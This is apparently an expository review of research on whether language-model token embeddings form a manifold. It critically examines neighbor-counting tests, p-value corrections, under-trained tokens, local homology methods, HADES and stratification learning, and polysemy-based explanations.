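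The results of Curry and colleagues show how much the choice of fitting range can affect estimates of dimension. For about 4,500 observations from their game-playing model, fitting slopes at radii from 40 to 60 gave local dimensions from 6 to 45. Fitting them between the 50th and 90th neighbors gave almost none above 21. They adopted the second range because the curves looked most linear there. Most estimates fell between 6 and 10 either way, so the choice mainly affected the highest estimates.

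In high dimensions, the test has only a narrow range of radii to work with. For 50,257 points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the center's thousandth neighbor is ten times as far away as its tenth in two dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the tenth neighbor is at distance 0.65 and the thousandth at 0.82. Robinson and colleagues plot curves for three GPT-2 tokens (the hash, dollar and cent signs) on axes that run from about 3.6 to 4.0 in radius and from 10 to 1,000 in neighbor count. The test can detect a change of slope only within this range.

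The narrow band also limits what we can conclude from a rejection. To test the 20-dimensional ball at these radii, we must assume a reach of at least 0.65, about two thirds of the cloud's radius. A surface with a reach this large hardly bends across the cloud. Rejecting it would not rule out a smooth surface with a reach of 0.5, which most people would not call sharply curved.

### A calibration run

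The three artificial shapes differ from a vocabulary in dimension, number of points and evenness of density. A calibration run could apply the unchanged test to point clouds that resemble a vocabulary in these respects but have known geometry. These clouds would have to be random samples rather than regular grids like those in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, because a 20-dimensional grid with ten points along each dimension would have $10^{20}$ points.

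For a comparison with GPT-2, each cloud should have 50,257 points in 768 dimensions. Five kinds of cloud would separate the problems described above:

| Cloud | What a rejection would indicate |
|---|---|
| Even density on a flat 20-dimensional torus | A fault in the t-test or the correction |
| Even density in a flat 20-dimensional ball | An effect of edges, beyond the rate on the torus |
| Smooth mixture of Gaussians fitted to GPT-2's tokens | An effect of uneven density |
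| Even density on a 20-dimensional sphere | An effect of curvature, beyond the rate on the torus |
| Flat 20-dimensional piece with a 5-dimensional piece attached | A correct detection, if it occurs near the join |

A flat torus is a cube with opposite faces joined. A 20-dimensional one fits into 40 dimensions as a product of 20 circles, but straight-line distances in that space match distances along the torus only at small radii. The simulation should therefore measure distances along the torus, so that the embedding doesn't affect the statistics.

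The Gaussian mixture matters most because no rejection on this cloud could come from a singular point, however unevenly the points are distributed. Its density is smooth and positive throughout the ambient space, which is a flat 768-dimensional manifold with infinite reach and no boundary. The mixture would need enough components to reproduce the dense and sparse regions of the real vocabulary, but not so many that each component shrinks to a single token.

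The radii should be fixed before anyone examines the results. If someone has to see the results to choose the radii, they should receive the real and artificial clouds in random order without labels. The test should be repeated on the sphere, where the reach is known, with maximum radii of one quarter, one half and all of the reach. This would show how small the maximum radius must be, relative to the reach, to prevent curvature from causing false rejections.

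With 100 clouds of each kind and an error rate of 0.05 for each whole cloud, only about five torus clouds should contain any rejections. At 12 hours per cloud, 100 clouds would take 50 days on the original desktop machine, or less if split across several machines. The clouds with a planted join would show how often the test detects a real change of dimension, and how far from the join.

If the mixture clouds produced about as many rejections as the real embeddings, uneven density would be enough to explain the number of rejections. If they produced far fewer, uneven density at the scale of the mixture's components could not explain the difference, leaving edges, curvature and singular points as possible explanations.

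## What the tests found in four language models

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues estimated the local dimension at every token of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. In 2025 they ran the neighbor-counting test on the same three models and on Pythia 6.9B, an open model built for research. As evidence against a manifold, they report that the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens and that the test rejects the null hypothesis at some tokens.

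### Local dimension in 2024

The 2024 results separate tokens that contain a digit from tokens that don't. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the tokens.

| Model | Non-numeric tokens | Median dimension | Numeric tokens | Median dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48,563 | 498 (384–566) | 1,694 | 15.8 (10.7–22.1) |
| Llemma 7B | 31,972 | 10.5 (9.4–11.2) | 44 | 6.8 (4.9–9.1) |
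| Mistral 7B | 31,985 | 5.6 (5.1–6.1) | 31 | 2.8 (0.5–5.2) |

The gap in GPT-2 is far too large to be sampling error. GPT-2's numeric tokens also sit close together. In *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbors together in two dimensions, and most of the numbers fell in their own cluster.

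A separate cluster of numbers could be a smooth component, so it doesn't require a singular point. Robinson and colleagues therefore argue that the dimension also changes within connected pieces. They found an abrupt change in dimension along a slice through a t-SNE map of GPT-2. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE can distort gaps. They consider it unlikely that the map joined separate pieces, since t-SNE pushes such groups apart. But a finite set of tokens has no connected pieces larger than one token unless we choose a distance at which to link them, and the t-SNE map doesn't determine that distance.

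The distribution of dimensions for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens had two peaks. The low-dimensional tokens were mostly whole words, many related to dates and current events. Word fragments became more common as the dimension rose.

Varying dimension is much weaker evidence against the manifold hypothesis for Llemma and Mistral. Numeric tokens make up about 0.1% of each vocabulary, and the other tokens have similar estimated dimensions. If every non-numeric token in Llemma had a true dimension of 10.5, maximum likelihood estimates from about 70 neighbors would still vary about as much as those in the table. Robinson and colleagues rely on t-SNE slices here too, and caution that the map of Mistral may not be representative.

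They also found knees in individual volume-versus-radius curves. In 2024 they described the curves for GPT-2's hash, dollar and cent signs as conclusive proof that the token embeddings are not a manifold. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues used the same three tokens to illustrate the formal test. The hash sign's curve had a slope of about 53 and showed no violation. The cent sign's curve changed slope once and the dollar sign's twice, but none of the three tokens reached the significance threshold of 0.001.

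### The same embeddings at different radii

The 2025 study estimated two dimensions for each token, one at smaller radii and one at larger radii. Its medians cover numeric and non-numeric tokens together.

| Model | Smaller radii (middle half) | Larger radii (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) |
| Mistral 7B | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) |
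| Pythia 6.9B | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) |

GPT-2's median estimated dimension falls from 389 to 14 as the radius grows, so the choice of radius affects the estimate about as much as whether a token is a word or a number. The 2024 comparison used a fixed range of neighbor counts and let the radii vary, so part of the gap between numbers in a tight cluster and words in a sparse region could come from measuring them at different radii.

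Llemma's value at all three quartiles is 4,096, its ambient dimension. This looks like an upper limit imposed on a nearly vertical curve rather than a measurement. The 2024 study had found such vertical stretches. About 100 of the nearest tokens were at the same distance from each of the two Llemma tokens it plotted, and about 150 were at the same distance from a typical Mistral token. Robinson and colleagues suspected that rounded coordinates caused these ties and started their fits beyond the tied neighbors, which gave a median of 10.5 for Llemma.

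It would help to know what these methods report for embeddings with no structure at all. Robinson and colleagues checked their 2024 estimator on shapes of dimension 1 to 3, and neither study reports a run on random or untrained embeddings. But we can calculate roughly what to expect. Training usually starts from independent random entries. If each entry is Gaussian with variance 1, the squared distance from a typical vector to the others has

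$$\text{mean } 2D, \qquad \text{variance } 6D,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions, the tenth neighbor is at a distance of about 36.1 and the thousandth at about 37.4. The slope between them is about 130, although the cloud fills all 768 dimensions. With 32,016 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the slope is about 300.

These slopes would be nearly the same at every token, so randomness cannot explain why GPT-2's number tokens differ from its word tokens. Nor can it explain the low estimates for Llemma and Mistral, so training clearly changed the geometry. However, a random cloud would not have a constant slope either. In 768 dimensions, its slope falls from about 160 at the tenth neighbor to about 105 at the thousandth. With long enough windows, the test would detect this decline and reject the manifold hypothesis, even though the points were sampled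 from a smooth density on flat space.

### Rarely trained tokens

Some of the structure may come from tokens that the model hardly ever saw. Developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never occur in training. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is notorious for making models behave strangely. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to find such tokens from the embeddings.

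The embedding of an unseen token depends on whether the model uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens. Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral use separate matrices, so a token's row in the input matrix changes only when that token appears, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly during training. An unseen token's row therefore stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, and every training step adjusts every row as a possible prediction. The rows for its unseen tokens drift in a shared direction, so they can end up close together without being near zero.

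Land and Bartolo checked their indicators, which include the length of a token's input row, on OLMo, a model with public training data. The indicators correlated strongly with how often a token occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude. Frequency therefore affects the geometry of the whole vocabulary.

Rarely trained tokens could explain the equidistant neighbors in Llemma and Mistral. Land and Bartolo found that the Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 bytes. Many of the 128 byte tokens for basic characters duplicate a normal token, so the tokenizer never produces them. Llemma descends from Llama 2, so Llemma and Mistral probably each have around a hundred embedding rows that training never used.

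Suppose these rows are close to zero, and ordinary tokens have length $L$ and point in unrelated directions. Two ordinary tokens are then about $1.41L$ apart, but each is about $L$ from every near-zero token. The near-zero tokens are therefore the nearest neighbors of every ordinary token, all at almost the same distance.

Such a cluster could also produce a low dimension estimate. Take the random cloud in 4,096 dimensions and replace 150 of its tokens with near-zero vectors. An ordinary token now has 150 neighbors at distance $L$ and its thousandth neighbor at about $1.39L$. A straight line between those two points on the volume-versus-radius curve has a slope of

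$$\frac{\log(1000/150)}{\log 1.39} \approx 5.8,$$

which is close to Mistral's median of 5.6. The closeness is partly luck, because ending the line at the 5,000th neighbor gives a slope of about 10. But the example shows that a low estimate doesn't require a low-dimensional surface. The curve would also be nearly flat after the first 150 neighbors and then rise steeply. Robinson and colleagues interpreted upward bends in the curves of both models as negative curvature.

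The "isolated" tokens may have a similar origin. Nearly half of the numeric tokens in Llemma and Mistral had an estimated dimension of 0, which Robinson and colleagues took to mean that no other tokens were nearby. However, their fits started at about the 100th neighbor in Llemma and the 150th in Mistral, and a token far from all the others would have a steep curve over that range. For instance, if the rest of the vocabulary lay within 1 unit of a point 10 units from the token, a ball growing around the token would take in all 32,000 tokens between radii of 9 and 11, and the curve's average slope would be about 50.

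A token inside the near-zero cluster would have a slope close to 0, because its first 150 or so neighbors would be extremely close and the next ones far away. Dey and colleagues counted the byte codes for digits as numeric tokens, so up to ten of Llemma's 44 could belong to such a cluster. Both models also had a small low-dimensional region of non-printing characters, which are probably unused tokens too. Listing the equidistant neighbors and their lengths would be a simple way to check this explanation.

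Work on glitch tokens, tokens that cause odd behavior, supports the idea that they cluster. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) examines 7,895 of them and presents a detector that searches for clusters in the embeddings. *GlitchProber* (2024) cautions that such detectors are not precise across all models, so clustering is at best an imperfect marker. Glitch tokens remain a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair them by splitting the affected text into different tokens.

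### Counting the rejections

The formal test rejected the manifold hypothesis at a total of 195 tokens across the four models, or about 0.12% of their combined vocabularies. The table compares each model's count with the number expected by chance at a threshold of 0.001, assuming the p-values are valid but not corrected for the number of tokens.

| Model | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Bundle rejections | Smallest p-value |
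|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 | 50 | 19 | $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Llemma 7B | 33 | 32 | 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 32 | 3 | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 | 50 | 0 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The counts are therefore impressive only if the correction covered the whole vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni method and describe their smallest p-values as "accounting for multiple testing". They don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether the correction covered all tokens or only the windows examined around one token.

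If the correction covered all tokens, the 195 rejections are strong evidence against the null model. GPT-2's smallest uncorrected p-value, for the token "Xan", would then be about $6 \times 10^{-13}$.

If it covered only the windows of one token, we can apply the missing correction to the listed p-values:

- At an error rate of 0.001 per model, only Llemma's "clojure" survives.
- At 0.05, seven tokens survive. They are "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia.

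These seven are significant at 0.05 under either reading. Each model has at least one, which would be enough to reject the null model for all four. But that conclusion depends on the t-test being accurate far into its tail, and the test's assumptions fail even for evenly scattered points.

The observed counts are close to the number expected by chance, 0.001 times the vocabulary size, which suggests that the narrower correction is more likely. A correction across all tokens would not explain this match. The evidence is weak, though, because a t-test with inaccurate p-values may not produce the nominal number of false rejections.

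However, the listed p-values tend to be smaller than chance alone would produce. Valid p-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly, so about half of the 195 should be below 0.0005, but 129 are. Across the four vocabularies, chance would produce about 1.6 uncorrected p-values below $10^{-5}$, but there are 18. Either some tokens depart from the null model or the test produces too many extreme values. The calibration run proposed earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

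GPT-2's list also contains "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, with different p-values, so its 68 entries may be tests rather than distinct tokens. If the list includes more than one manifold test per token, the number expected by chance is higher than 50.

The bundle rejections are not independent evidence, because all 23 tokens also appear in the manifold lists, with p-values that match almost exactly after rounding. They are the manifold rejections in which the slope rose instead of falling. If the slope were constant and the random error symmetric, about half the rejections would be rises. The large majority are falls, which suggests that slopes tend to decline with radius, as they do in a random cloud or near an edge.

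If the correction did not cover all tokens, "Xan" is the only bundle rejection that remains significant at the 0.05 level. *A Type Theory of Sense* describes the bundle rejections in three models as significant at $p < 3 \times 10^{-7}$, but only GPT-2 has a p-value that small. The smallest p-values are about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in Llemma and $8 \times 10^{-5}$ in Mistral.

### Which tokens reject a manifold

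Robinson and colleagues report that the rejecting tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of a word. In Pythia, nearly all are word fragments or short sequences with little meaning of their own. Llemma and Mistral have both kinds.

The paper's token lists fit this summary poorly. Of the 68 tokens listed for GPT-2, 45 are marked as tokens that must start a word, and the other 23 include "Disney", "Georgia" and "efficient". About half of Pythia's 54 tokens are whole English words, such as "reasonable", "Hebrew" and "chairman". The summary also lacks a comparison with the rest of the vocabulary. Most words in running text follow a space, so tokens that begin words are common, and 45 out of 68 may be close to their share of the whole vocabulary.

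The second explanation is that some words have multiple meanings. In 2020, Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius linked singular points in word vectors to multiple meanings, and Robinson and colleagues note that several tokens with bundle rejections are homonyms. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. But the same list includes "laughable", "Malaysian" and "donor", which have no obvious second meaning. Many English words can be both nouns and verbs, so a random selection would contain several. Supporting this explanation would require showing that tokens with bundle rejections have more meanings than tokens of similar frequency without them.

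Robinson and colleagues also report that bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, and consider this consistent with the explanation based on multiple meanings. Their table shows the opposite, with 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

Poor training does not directly explain the rejections at individual tokens. Land and Bartolo's examples of under-trained tokens in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral include "RandomRedditor", "FFIRMED" and "Mediabestanden". None of their examples appears in the lists of rejections for those models, which contain many ordinary words. But a cluster of unused tokens can change a well-trained token's growth curve when the ball expanding around that token reaches the cluster. Researchers could check for this by removing the under-trained tokens and running the test again.

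### Models with the same vocabulary

Robinson and colleagues report that Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens, so they attribute the differences between the two models' rejections to training. But the 2024 counts show that the token sets differ, with 44 numeric tokens in one model and 31 in the other, although both vocabularies have about 32,000 entries. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the tokenizer.

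The lists for Llemma and Mistral have no legible token in common. If the irregularities came from the words themselves, we would expect at least some overlap, so this is some evidence against word meaning as the main cause. But it doesn't distinguish an effect of training from chance. If every rejection were a false alarm, random lists of 33 and 40 tokens would share only 0.04 tokens on average, even if the two vocabularies were identical.

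Better comparisons are available. Land and Bartolo list several models that share a tokenizer, and training makes a large difference to their unused tokens:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

Land and Bartolo attribute the higher counts for Phi-2 and GPT-J to training data that was probably less similar to the text behind the tokenizer. Pythia and OLMo are especially useful to compare because both have separate input and output matrices. If rare tokens cause many of the rejections, OLMo should have more rejections than Pythia. If the language itself causes them, they should occur at the same tokens in both models.

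### Replications

No published study appears to have repeated the test on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-ups concern models that play games or navigate. Curry and colleagues did not formally test individual points in their game-playing transformer.

Curry and Speranzon examined 48,500 embeddings from an agent trained on navigation tasks and added a second singularity test, HADES. In one task, the points that HADES flagged matched groups with distinctive growth curves. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. However, the data came from 250 paths of 194 steps each, so a small ball may contain mostly successive steps of one path while a larger ball takes in other paths. That could bend the growth curve without any singular point. Curry and Speranzon made a weaker claim for another task, where they had no HADES result.

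Papers on language models mostly cite the 2025 result and adjust their assumptions to it. *Manifold Bandits*, for example, treats the result as a criticism of a single global manifold, not of local regularity. This reading fits the evidence from varying dimension, which compares distant parts of the vocabulary, but not the individual rejections. Each rejection, if valid, is a failure of regularity in the neighborhood of one token.

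## Finding singular points by local homology

Counting a token's neighbors within increasing distances measures how fast the volume around it grows, but not how the space there is connected. Local homology describes how the space is connected by counting the pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes around a point. It can distinguish the crossing of two lines from an ordinary point on one line, although the space has dimension 1 at both.

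### Counting pieces, loops and holes

Homology applies to shapes built from simplices, which are points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A simplex with $i+1$ corners has dimension $i$. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains all their faces.

The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. If a part occurs twice in a boundary, the two copies cancel. A cycle is a set of simplices whose boundary cancels completely, such as a closed loop of edges. Some cycles surround a hole, while others merely outline a filled region. Homology counts the independent cycles that are not outlines:

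$$b_i = \dim \ker \partial_i - \operatorname{rank} \partial_{i+1},$$

where $\partial_i$ is the matrix that takes each $i$-dimensional simplex to its boundary. The number $b_i$ is the rank of the homology in degree $i$. It gives the number of separate pieces for $i=0$, loops for $i=1$ and enclosed voids for $i=2$.

The three edges of a hollow triangle form one cycle, so $b_1 = 1$. If we fill in the triangle, the cycle becomes its boundary, so $b_1$ falls to 0. The surface of a tetrahedron has one piece, no loops and one void. A sphere has the same counts, because homology depends only on a shape's topology, not on how we divide it into simplices.

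### Homology at a point

A small neighborhood of a point in a stratified space has no loops or voids, even if the point is singular, because a cone can always shrink to its tip. We have to remove the point to see the difference. The local homology of a space $X$ at $x$ is

$$H_i(X, X \setminus \{x\}).$$

In local homology at $x$, a cycle may have a boundary as long as the boundary avoids $x$. On a line, for example, a short segment through $x$ is a cycle in degree 1.

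As von Rohrscheidt and Rieck show in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022), we can calculate local homology from the set $L_x$ where a small sphere around $x$ meets the space:

$$\operatorname{rank} H_i(X, X \setminus \{x\}) = \tilde b_{i-1}(L_x).$$

Here $\tilde b_0$ is the number of pieces minus one, and $\tilde b_i = b_i$ for $i \geq 1$. $L_x$ is the full link of the point, including directions along the point's own stratum, which the link in the earlier cone formula leaves out.

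Around an ordinary point of a $d$-dimensional manifold, the full link is a sphere of dimension $d-1$. The local homology therefore has rank 1 in degree $d$ and rank 0 in every other degree. Singular points usually give a different result:

| Point | Full link | Pieces | Loops | Local homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary point of a surface | Circle | 1 | 1 | Rank 1 in degree 2 |
| Crossing of two lines | Four points | 4 | 0 | Rank 3 in degree 1 |
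| Spine of a three-page book | Three half-circles with shared ends | 1 | 2 | Rank 2 in degree 2 |
| Join of the lollipop | Circle and a separate point | 2 | 1 | Rank 1 in degrees 1 and 2 |
| Rim of a disc | Half-circle | 1 | 0 | Rank 0 in every degree |

For the book with three pages, a small sphere around a point on the spine meets each page in a half-circle. The three half-circles share the same two endpoints, where the sphere meets the spine, so they form a connected graph with three edges and two vertices. The number of independent loops in a connected graph is the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus one, which here is $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$.

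Local homology cannot detect a cusp, which is topologically an ordinary point. Different singular points can also have the same local homology. In *Inferring Local Homology from Sampled Stratified Spaces*, Bendich, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues (2007) describe a doughnut surface that narrows to a point and has a disc stretched across its central hole. At the pinch point, the full link is two circles joined by an arc. Elsewhere along the disc's edge, it is three half-circles, as in the book. Both links have one piece and two loops.

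### From a space to a sample

Mäder and Waas note that the definition of local homology requires letting the radius shrink to zero, which we can't do in a finite sample. Many methods instead replace the full link with an annulus, which consists of the neighbors whose distance from $x$ is between an inner radius $r$ and an outer radius $s$.

The next step is to connect the neighbors with a Vietoris–Rips complex. At scale $t$, this complex has an edge between any two points at most $t$ apart, a triangle for any three points within $t$ of one another, and so on. As $t$ grows, the separate points merge into one solid block. Persistent homology records the scales at which each feature appears and disappears, and the interval between them is the feature's bar. Long bars probably reflect the underlying shape, while short ones often come from gaps in the sample.

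Suppose two lines cross at right angles and we sample both at steps of 0.1. The annulus from $r=1$ to $s=2$ contains four short segments. They are separate pieces from $t=0.1$ until $t=1.41$, when their inner ends connect. Three of the four pieces then disappear by merging into the remaining one, which matches the rank of 3. The joined segments surround a square gap, which counts as a loop until $t=2$. This loop is an artifact, but its bar is only 0.59 long, so a rule that ignored bars shorter than $s-r=1$ would discard it.

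The same rule would miss a crossing at 30 degrees, because the segments would merge in pairs at $t=0.52$ and leave two pieces until $t=1.93$, which is almost what happens at an ordinary point on a line.

### Recovering strata

The 2007 paper gives conditions under which a sample has the right local homology. Bendich and colleagues replace each sample point with a ball of radius $\alpha$ and track the features near a chosen point as $\alpha$ grows. They make two assumptions:

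- Every sample point is within $\varepsilon$ of the space, and every point of the space is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample point.
- Thickening the space by up to $3\varepsilon$ neither creates nor destroys features within a distance $r$ of the chosen point.

The features of the sample that survive from $\alpha = \varepsilon$ to $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ then match those of the space at radius $r$.

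The second assumption concerns the unknown space, so we cannot confirm it from the sample alone. Bendich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of small loops. A dense sample shows the three local cycles where two loops meet, but a sparse sample could equally have come from a single smooth curve along the chain.

Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee's later paper, *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference* (2010), uses local homology to group points into strata. The method draws balls of radius $r$ around two nearby points and maps the local homology of each ball to that of their overlap. It pairs the points if both maps are one-to-one and onto, and chains of these pairs form the groups. To check the maps on a sample, it uses a technique from *Persistent Homology for Kernels, Images, and Cokernels* (2009) that tracks, at each scale, which features a map loses and which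 it fails to reach.

The local homology groups depend on the radius $r$. A point near a crossing is grouped with the crossing when $r$ is large and with the rest of its branch when $r$ is small. In *Local Homology Transfer and Stratification Learning* (2012), Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee therefore define a separate stratification for each radius and prove that their clustering is correct under certain conditions. *Sheaf-Theoretic Stratification Learning from Geometric and Topological Perspectives* (2017) extends local homology to spaces with finitely many points, where each point's smallest neighborhood replaces the limit over shrinking balls.

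Stolz, Tanner and colleagues (2019), in *Geometric anomaly detection in data*, offer a simpler procedure for data from manifolds of a known dimension $k$. For each point, it computes the barcode of an annulus in degree $k-1$ and counts the bars longer than $s-r$:

- No long bars: the point is near a boundary.
- One long bar: it is an ordinary manifold point.
- Two or more: it is near an intersection.

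They tested it on 6,040 possible shapes of cyclo-octane, a molecule with a ring of eight carbon atoms. The atoms' positions give 24 coordinates, but the shapes lie on two surfaces, a sphere and a Klein bottle, that meet along two circles. The points with two or more long bars clustered near those circles. The procedure also used 5,456 points from a surface in three-dimensional space to find the surface's four self-intersections.

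The rule works less well when the dimension varies. With $k=2$, the procedure would call the join of the lollipop an ordinary point, because it finds one long bar, from the circle, and ignores degree 0, where the separate point would show up. It would also label every point on the stick as a boundary point, because their annuli contain no loops.

### Comparing a neighborhood with flat space

Instead of counting bars, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck measure how far a neighborhood's barcode is from that of flat space. Their score, Euclidicity, takes four steps:

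1. Estimate the dimension $n$ at the point, or supply a value.
2. Take an annulus of neighbors and compute its barcode in degree $n-1$.
3. Scatter the same number of points evenly over an annulus with the same radii in flat $n$-dimensional space, and compute that barcode too.
4. Find the matching between the two barcodes that keeps the largest shift in any bar's endpoints as small as possible. Average this shift over a grid of inner and outer radii.

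For a smooth manifold, the score approaches zero as the sample grows and the radii shrink. Using several radii makes the score less sensitive to a bad choice of scale. In a comparison with the procedure of Stolz and colleagues, the single-scale method gave many more false alarms.

To test the score, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck glued two spheres together at one point, in dimensions 2, 3 and 4. The glued point scored far higher than 50 randomly chosen points in every case. But they increased the sample tenfold with each added dimension to keep it equally dense, from 20,000 points to 2 million.

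The results on real data are harder to interpret. For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the paper assumes a dimension of 10 and uses up to 50 neighbors. Images that a neural network misclassified had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. The paper interprets the score here as a measure of geometric complexity, which can be high without a singular point. In measurements of about 220,000 cells, the highest-scoring points had slightly lower estimated dimensions than the lowest-scoring ones, mostly 12 to 14 compared with 13 to 16. Separate smooth components of different dimensions could also produce this difference.

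*HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) looks for singular points without using homology. Curry and Speranzon used the same method on a navigation agent. The method first estimates the dimension around a point with local PCA. It then projects the neighbors onto the directions that PCA kept and compares them with points spread evenly over a disc of that dimension. At a crossing of two lines, for example, the neighbors vary in two directions but fill only an X in the disc. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions, and gives a p-value for each point.

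Lim and colleagues prove that HADES detects the intersection of two manifolds of the same dimension, given a large enough sample and crossing angles bounded away from zero. Points much closer to the intersection than the chosen radius get high scores, points much further away get low scores, and the scores in between are ambiguous. In tests on artificial balls, spheres and discs, a random singular point scored higher than a random ordinary point at least 89% of the time in every case. HADES also found the two circles in the cyclo-octane data in 5 seconds, while the method of Stolz and colleagues took at least several hours of parallel processing.

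HADES can detect sharp corners, which local homology misses, but it also reacts to uneven density, because a smooth surface with a dense patch does not resemble an evenly filled disc. On MNIST, irregular handwriting scored highest, which Lim and colleagues attribute to the lack of similar images nearby. In a vocabulary, a token in a sparse region could score high for the same reason.

HADES also chooses its settings automatically, trying several radii and thresholds and favoring those whose flagged points form coherent groups. This suits a curve of intersections with many points nearby, but it could penalize settings that correctly flag scattered, isolated tokens.

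HADES can also test a whole dataset, because the p-values from a manifold should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 8,000 points, a score based on an excess of small p-values separated artificial manifolds from singular spaces perfectly. Two general tests of whether the p-values were evenly spread scored only about 70%, possibly because the p-values from the manifolds weren't evenly spread either.

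### What any method can recover

A minimax result gives the best accuracy that any method can guarantee in the worst case. In *A theory of stratification learning*, Aamari and Berenfeld (2024) prove such results for independent points drawn from a mixture of smooth manifolds, one for each dimension present. The manifolds can cross themselves and each other, and one can lie entirely inside another. Their curvature and volume must be bounded, but the reach can be zero.

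They also provide an algorithm, Slabeling, that searches for one-dimensional pieces first and then for pieces of higher dimension. For each small group of $d+1$ nearby points, it builds a slab, a thin $d$-dimensional disc of width $h$ and thickness proportional to $h^2$. A smooth surface bends away from its tangent by about $h^2$ over a distance $h$, so a slab this thick can hold a whole patch of it. If the slab contains enough points, the algorithm assigns the group to dimension $d$. It removes the assigned points before searching dimension $d+1$.

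A slab can distinguish a curve from a surface because it covers much less of the surface. A one-dimensional slab contains a length of about $h$ along a curve but an area of only about $h^3$ on a surface.

With enough points, the algorithm finds the correct number of manifolds and their dimensions with high probability. It also locates each manifold to within an error proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2/d},$$

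where $n$ is the number of points and $d$ is that manifold's dimension. No method can guarantee a faster rate. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes twice as many points for a surface and about 1,000 times as many for a 20-dimensional manifold. The algorithm also assigns most points to the correct manifold, and mistakes become rarer when the dimensions are further apart.

Other properties cannot be recovered reliably from any number of points:

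- The dimension at a given point: if a curve lies inside a surface, points on the surface right beside the curve look the same as points on it.
- Homology: a sphere is almost indistinguishable from two concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, although the second shape has twice as many pieces and voids.
- Distances measured along the space: a gap too narrow to detect can make two points unreachable from each other.

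Aamari and Berenfeld show that we can learn which dimensions occur in a dataset without limiting the reach, but that we must limit it to learn the dataset's homology. For a vocabulary, this makes a claim about the overall mix of dimensions easier to support than a claim about one token near a junction. However, their guarantees assume noise-free, independent points with a density between fixed limits, and a vocabulary may not meet any of these conditions.

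### Words with several meanings

*Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) proposes a reason to expect singular points in word vectors. It studies embeddings that give each word a single vector, as a language model does for each token. The vector for "mole" should be close to the vectors for "birthmark" and "counterspy", which should be far from each other. The paper imagines a smooth space of meanings in which each sense of "mole" has its own point. Giving all the senses one vector glues these points together and produces what the paper calls a pinched manifold.

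If the meaning space has dimension 2 or more, removing an ordinary point leaves its neighborhood in one piece, while removing a word where $k$ meanings are glued together leaves $k$ pieces. The number of pieces should therefore reflect the number of meanings.

This argument shows that gluing would create singular points, but not that training arranges words this way. The words related to the two senses of "mole" could instead form two separate regions, with "mole" between them and neither region reaching it.

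To test the idea, they trained 127,151 word vectors with the fastText algorithm on a text of 65 million words. They then calculated a "topological polysemy" score for each word:

1. Scale all vectors to length 1.
2. Take the word's $n$ nearest neighbors, leaving out the word itself.
3. Move the word to the origin and scale each neighbor's vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
4. Compute the barcode of these directions in degree 0, which records how separate pieces merge.
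5. Compare it with an empty barcode, which amounts to adding up the bar lengths, apart from a constant factor.

They compared the score with two counts of meanings. One came from SemEval-2010, a shared task on distinguishing word senses, for which people had sorted uses of 100 words by meaning. The other came from WordNet, a dictionary database. The table gives the correlations.

| Score compared with | Words | 10 neighbors | 40 neighbors | 50 neighbors | 60 neighbors | 100 neighbors |
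|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval meanings | 100 | −0.001 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.414 | 0.333 |
| WordNet meanings | 62,049 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Word frequency | 127,151 | 0.002 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.008 | −0.013 |

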